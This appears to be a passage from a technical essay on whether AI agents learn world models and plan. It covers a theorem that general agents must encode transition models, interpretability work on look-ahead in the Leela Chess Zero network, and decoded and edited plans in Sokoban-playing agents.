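But an agent may not need to plan at all. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. On the small grid, the policy "go up if nothing blocks the way, otherwise go left" reaches the goal with the wall in either place. This policy depends on the current state but doesn't predict anything.

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent has a component that predicts the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to compare actions. MuZero, for example, learns a model of its environment and uses it to run a search. A model-free agent is built without such a component and learns from reward which actions tend to work. These labels describe how researchers built an agent, so we can't infer from them what it learned internally during training.

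*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces the case for model-free agents to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent that can observe its surroundings again after every step does not need an internal model of them.

Chess endgame databases are an extreme example of acting well without a model. They list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left, so a program can play these positions perfectly by looking them up. But the programs that built the databases had to work out the consequences of moves from the rules of chess. A policy can therefore store the results of earlier planning, and a neural network trained to copy a planner's moves might do the same.

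### What a general agent has to encode

A simple rule is enough for a fixed goal on a small grid. Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals, and proved that its policy must contain a transition model. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can observe the state completely and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows an action never change.
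- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and switching on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- The agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action when it has the same goal and history. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

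Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can then compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.098 if the agent can handle goals of depth 50, and at most 0.022 for depth 1,000. The agent doesn't have to be very reliable, since at depth 1,000 the error is at most 0.029 even for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate.

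The bound is less informative for rare events. With P = 0.001, a depth of 50 and δ = 0.1, the error can be almost seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent without learning what happens in unusual cases.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time and then swings shut. We pick a number r and give the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left first, and then the door must open on at most r of ten pushes, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open on more than r. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so the first turn is the only decision that affects its chances.

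| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The better turn changes from right to left at r = 3. Someone who saw only the first turns of a perfect robot could work out that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More pushes would narrow this range.

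An imperfect robot's choices show only roughly where the switch should be. With δ = 0.5, it could turn the wrong way at r = 2 or r = 3, where the worse option still has more than half the chance of the better one, but not at r = 1 or r = 4. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

This result does not apply to agents that have only one-step goals. If one action opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, a one-step agent will choose the first. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, so we can't usefully bound either probability from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure for estimating the probabilities from behaviour can do better, even if the one-step agent is optimal. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a transition model in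 such an agent.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the agent being competent at every goal, at least in a very small environment.

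### Encoded, but not necessarily used

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. That is true of the information an agent must learn, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions. Their procedure would extract accurate transition probabilities from the table, even though the table never computes the consequence of an action. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a simple probe could read the transition model from an agent's activations.

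Richens and colleagues also reject an older argument for the same conclusion, the good regulator theorem of 1970. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They say the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller has a deterministic policy, which could be as simple as taking the same action in every state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't observe the whole state. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because a robot in the door example could choose its first turn by tossing a coin and have at least half of the best possible chance of success for every r, without knowing anything about the door.

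The assumption of general competence is harder to relax. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent lacks this competence, there is a different set of transition probabilities under which the same behaviour would meet the standard, so the agent's policy doesn't determine every transition. Most real agents probably lack general competence, since they are good at some tasks and poor at others.

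An agent trained for a single reward may need even less of a model. In an online discussion of Nanda's Othello results, one commenter argued that such an agent has to model only what affects its reward. He imagined a version of Othello with a button on the first turn that wins the game. The best possible agent would learn only to press the button. He added that outside simple problems, most agents never train long enough to discard everything that doesn't affect reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) formalizes this idea by measuring how much a policy reveals about its environment if it is optimal for only one reward function. The blind navigation agents seem consistent with this idea, since their memories leave out detours.

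### A chess network without its search

So no theorem can settle whether a particular network plans. Researchers have to examine its computation, which might involve stored patterns, learned look-ahead, or search. A network that relies on stored patterns goes straight from a familiar kind of position to a good move. A network with learned look-ahead represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. A network that searches compares several possible sequences of moves, and only search fully meets the definition of planning.

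Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves and a search program explores what they lead to. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network alone chooses a move after a single pass through its 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

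Unlike Chess-GPT, Leela receives the board itself, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the state from a list of moves. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as one position in its input sequence, which lets researchers examine the activations for a particular square.

Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

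They tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Make a small change to the puzzle's board, such as adding or removing a piece. The researchers selected changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's output.
2. Run Leela on the changed board and record its activations.
3. Run it on the original board, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with the recorded ones.
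4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. For a move with probability p, these are log(p / (1 − p)).

Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square after layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and any square the researchers had changed, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

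### How information about a later move reaches the first

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single number that controls this connection, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. That is a remarkably large effect for one number, since the network computes about 1.5 million of them for each position.

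Other heads mostly connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

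These heads may contribute to a transition model, since the effects of a rook on h4 depend on which squares it can reach from there. But Leela didn't have to learn all of this from games, because the input for each square already includes the squares some piece could reach from it in one move.

A probe could also read the later move. It compares the activations on two squares and gives each candidate square y the score

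(U h_y)ᵀ(V h₁) + c.

Here h₁ holds the activations on the first move's destination square, h_y holds those on square y, and the probe learns U, V and c. The probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Together, these results are good evidence that Leela has learned to look ahead. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one sequence of moves per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult puzzles. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Leela may look ahead much less in ordinary positions.

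Stored patterns are harder to rule out. Leela learned by imitating the results of tree searches that used an earlier network, so training rewarded it for reproducing the output of planning. It might have learned a whole combination as one pattern, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook. Such a pattern would include the third move, which could explain why that move's square matters even if the network never computed what the first move leads to. A table of first moves alone would not explain this.

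### Alternative moves and overruled solutions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on longer sequences and on positions with two good moves. Patching showed that the fifth move's square usually matters too. A probe could decode some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so seven moves seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

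For the second test, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line of play often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is some evidence of search, because we would expect it if Leela compares where the two lines lead. But the test covers only two lines in each position, and the positions were chosen because the two first moves were about equally likely.

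Cruz also found signs of pattern matching. The attention head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the preceding move and the next move goes elsewhere. It responds to this arrangement whether it occurs early or late in a sequence, and more strongly when the sequence ends in checkmate. The head could be performing a reusable step in a look-ahead procedure or detecting a common kind of combination. Cruz says that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

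Even when Leela looks ahead, the result doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. Patching and probes gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, so it seems that the look-ahead worked and later layers overrode it.

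In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favor safe play in general. When they adjusted the activations after layer 13 to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also checked that training hadn't taught Leela to avoid these solutions. The search that supplies its training targets would have put 93% of the weight on the correct move.

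Leela also has an output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the overruled puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. Using it to compare the two resulting positions would therefore nearly always have identified the better move, but Leela evidently doesn't make this comparison reliably in a single pass. In the network studied without its search program, look-ahead is one of several influences on the choice of move, and learned preferences can outweigh it.

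### Planning in Sokoban

Better evidence of search comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. It is model-free, yet agents of this design outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

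The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer's memory is an eight-by-eight grid, like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. Before each action, the network updates its memory three times, so it can keep computing while the board stays the same.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They don't require a separate world model. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square:

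- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

The correct labels for these facts depend on what the agent does later. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for the square in question. The probes did far better than ones that received only the board, so they weren't just computing the solution from the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

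The routes also developed over time. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In some examples, the agent formed a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. Stored patterns don't easily explain such revisions, but Bush and colleagues present only selected examples and don't report how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

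They gave the agent extra time by making it stand still for its first five steps, which allowed 15 more memory updates before it could act. Over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more closely with each update, as expected if it was still working out what to do. They also compared versions of the agent saved during its first 50 million training steps. In versions with more accurate decoded plans, extra time led to a larger increase in the number of puzzles solved. This correlation is weaker evidence, because both measures could rise as training continues.

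### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each square of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory. They also added a vector for the direction that starts the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives success rates for edits to each layer, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

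| Layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random vectors worked quite often, perhaps because any large disturbance along the short route can keep the agent from taking it. The probe's vectors were much more reliable, especially in the third layer. They steered the agent onto the long route, whereas the disturbance to Li and Liu's maze agent only made it play worse. The edit specified only the start of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route.

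The edits establish that the agent acts on its plans, but they don't show how it predicts the consequences of a push, which a search requires. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of the answer in the weights of a similar network. The network stores planned pushes in separate sets of activations, one for each direction. A high value on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in that direction. The network then applies small tables of weights at every square to extend the plan to the next one. For example, if the plan is to push a box right, the weights raise the value one square further right, because the push will move the box there.

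These weights encode how each action changes a position, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. The network extends plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. The network has therefore learned part of a world model, which its designers did not build in, and uses it in something very close to a search.

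Learning to plan may be unusually easy in Sokoban, because what happens on a square depends mostly on its neighbours and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an agent without such a convenient structure would learn to plan in a less regular environment.
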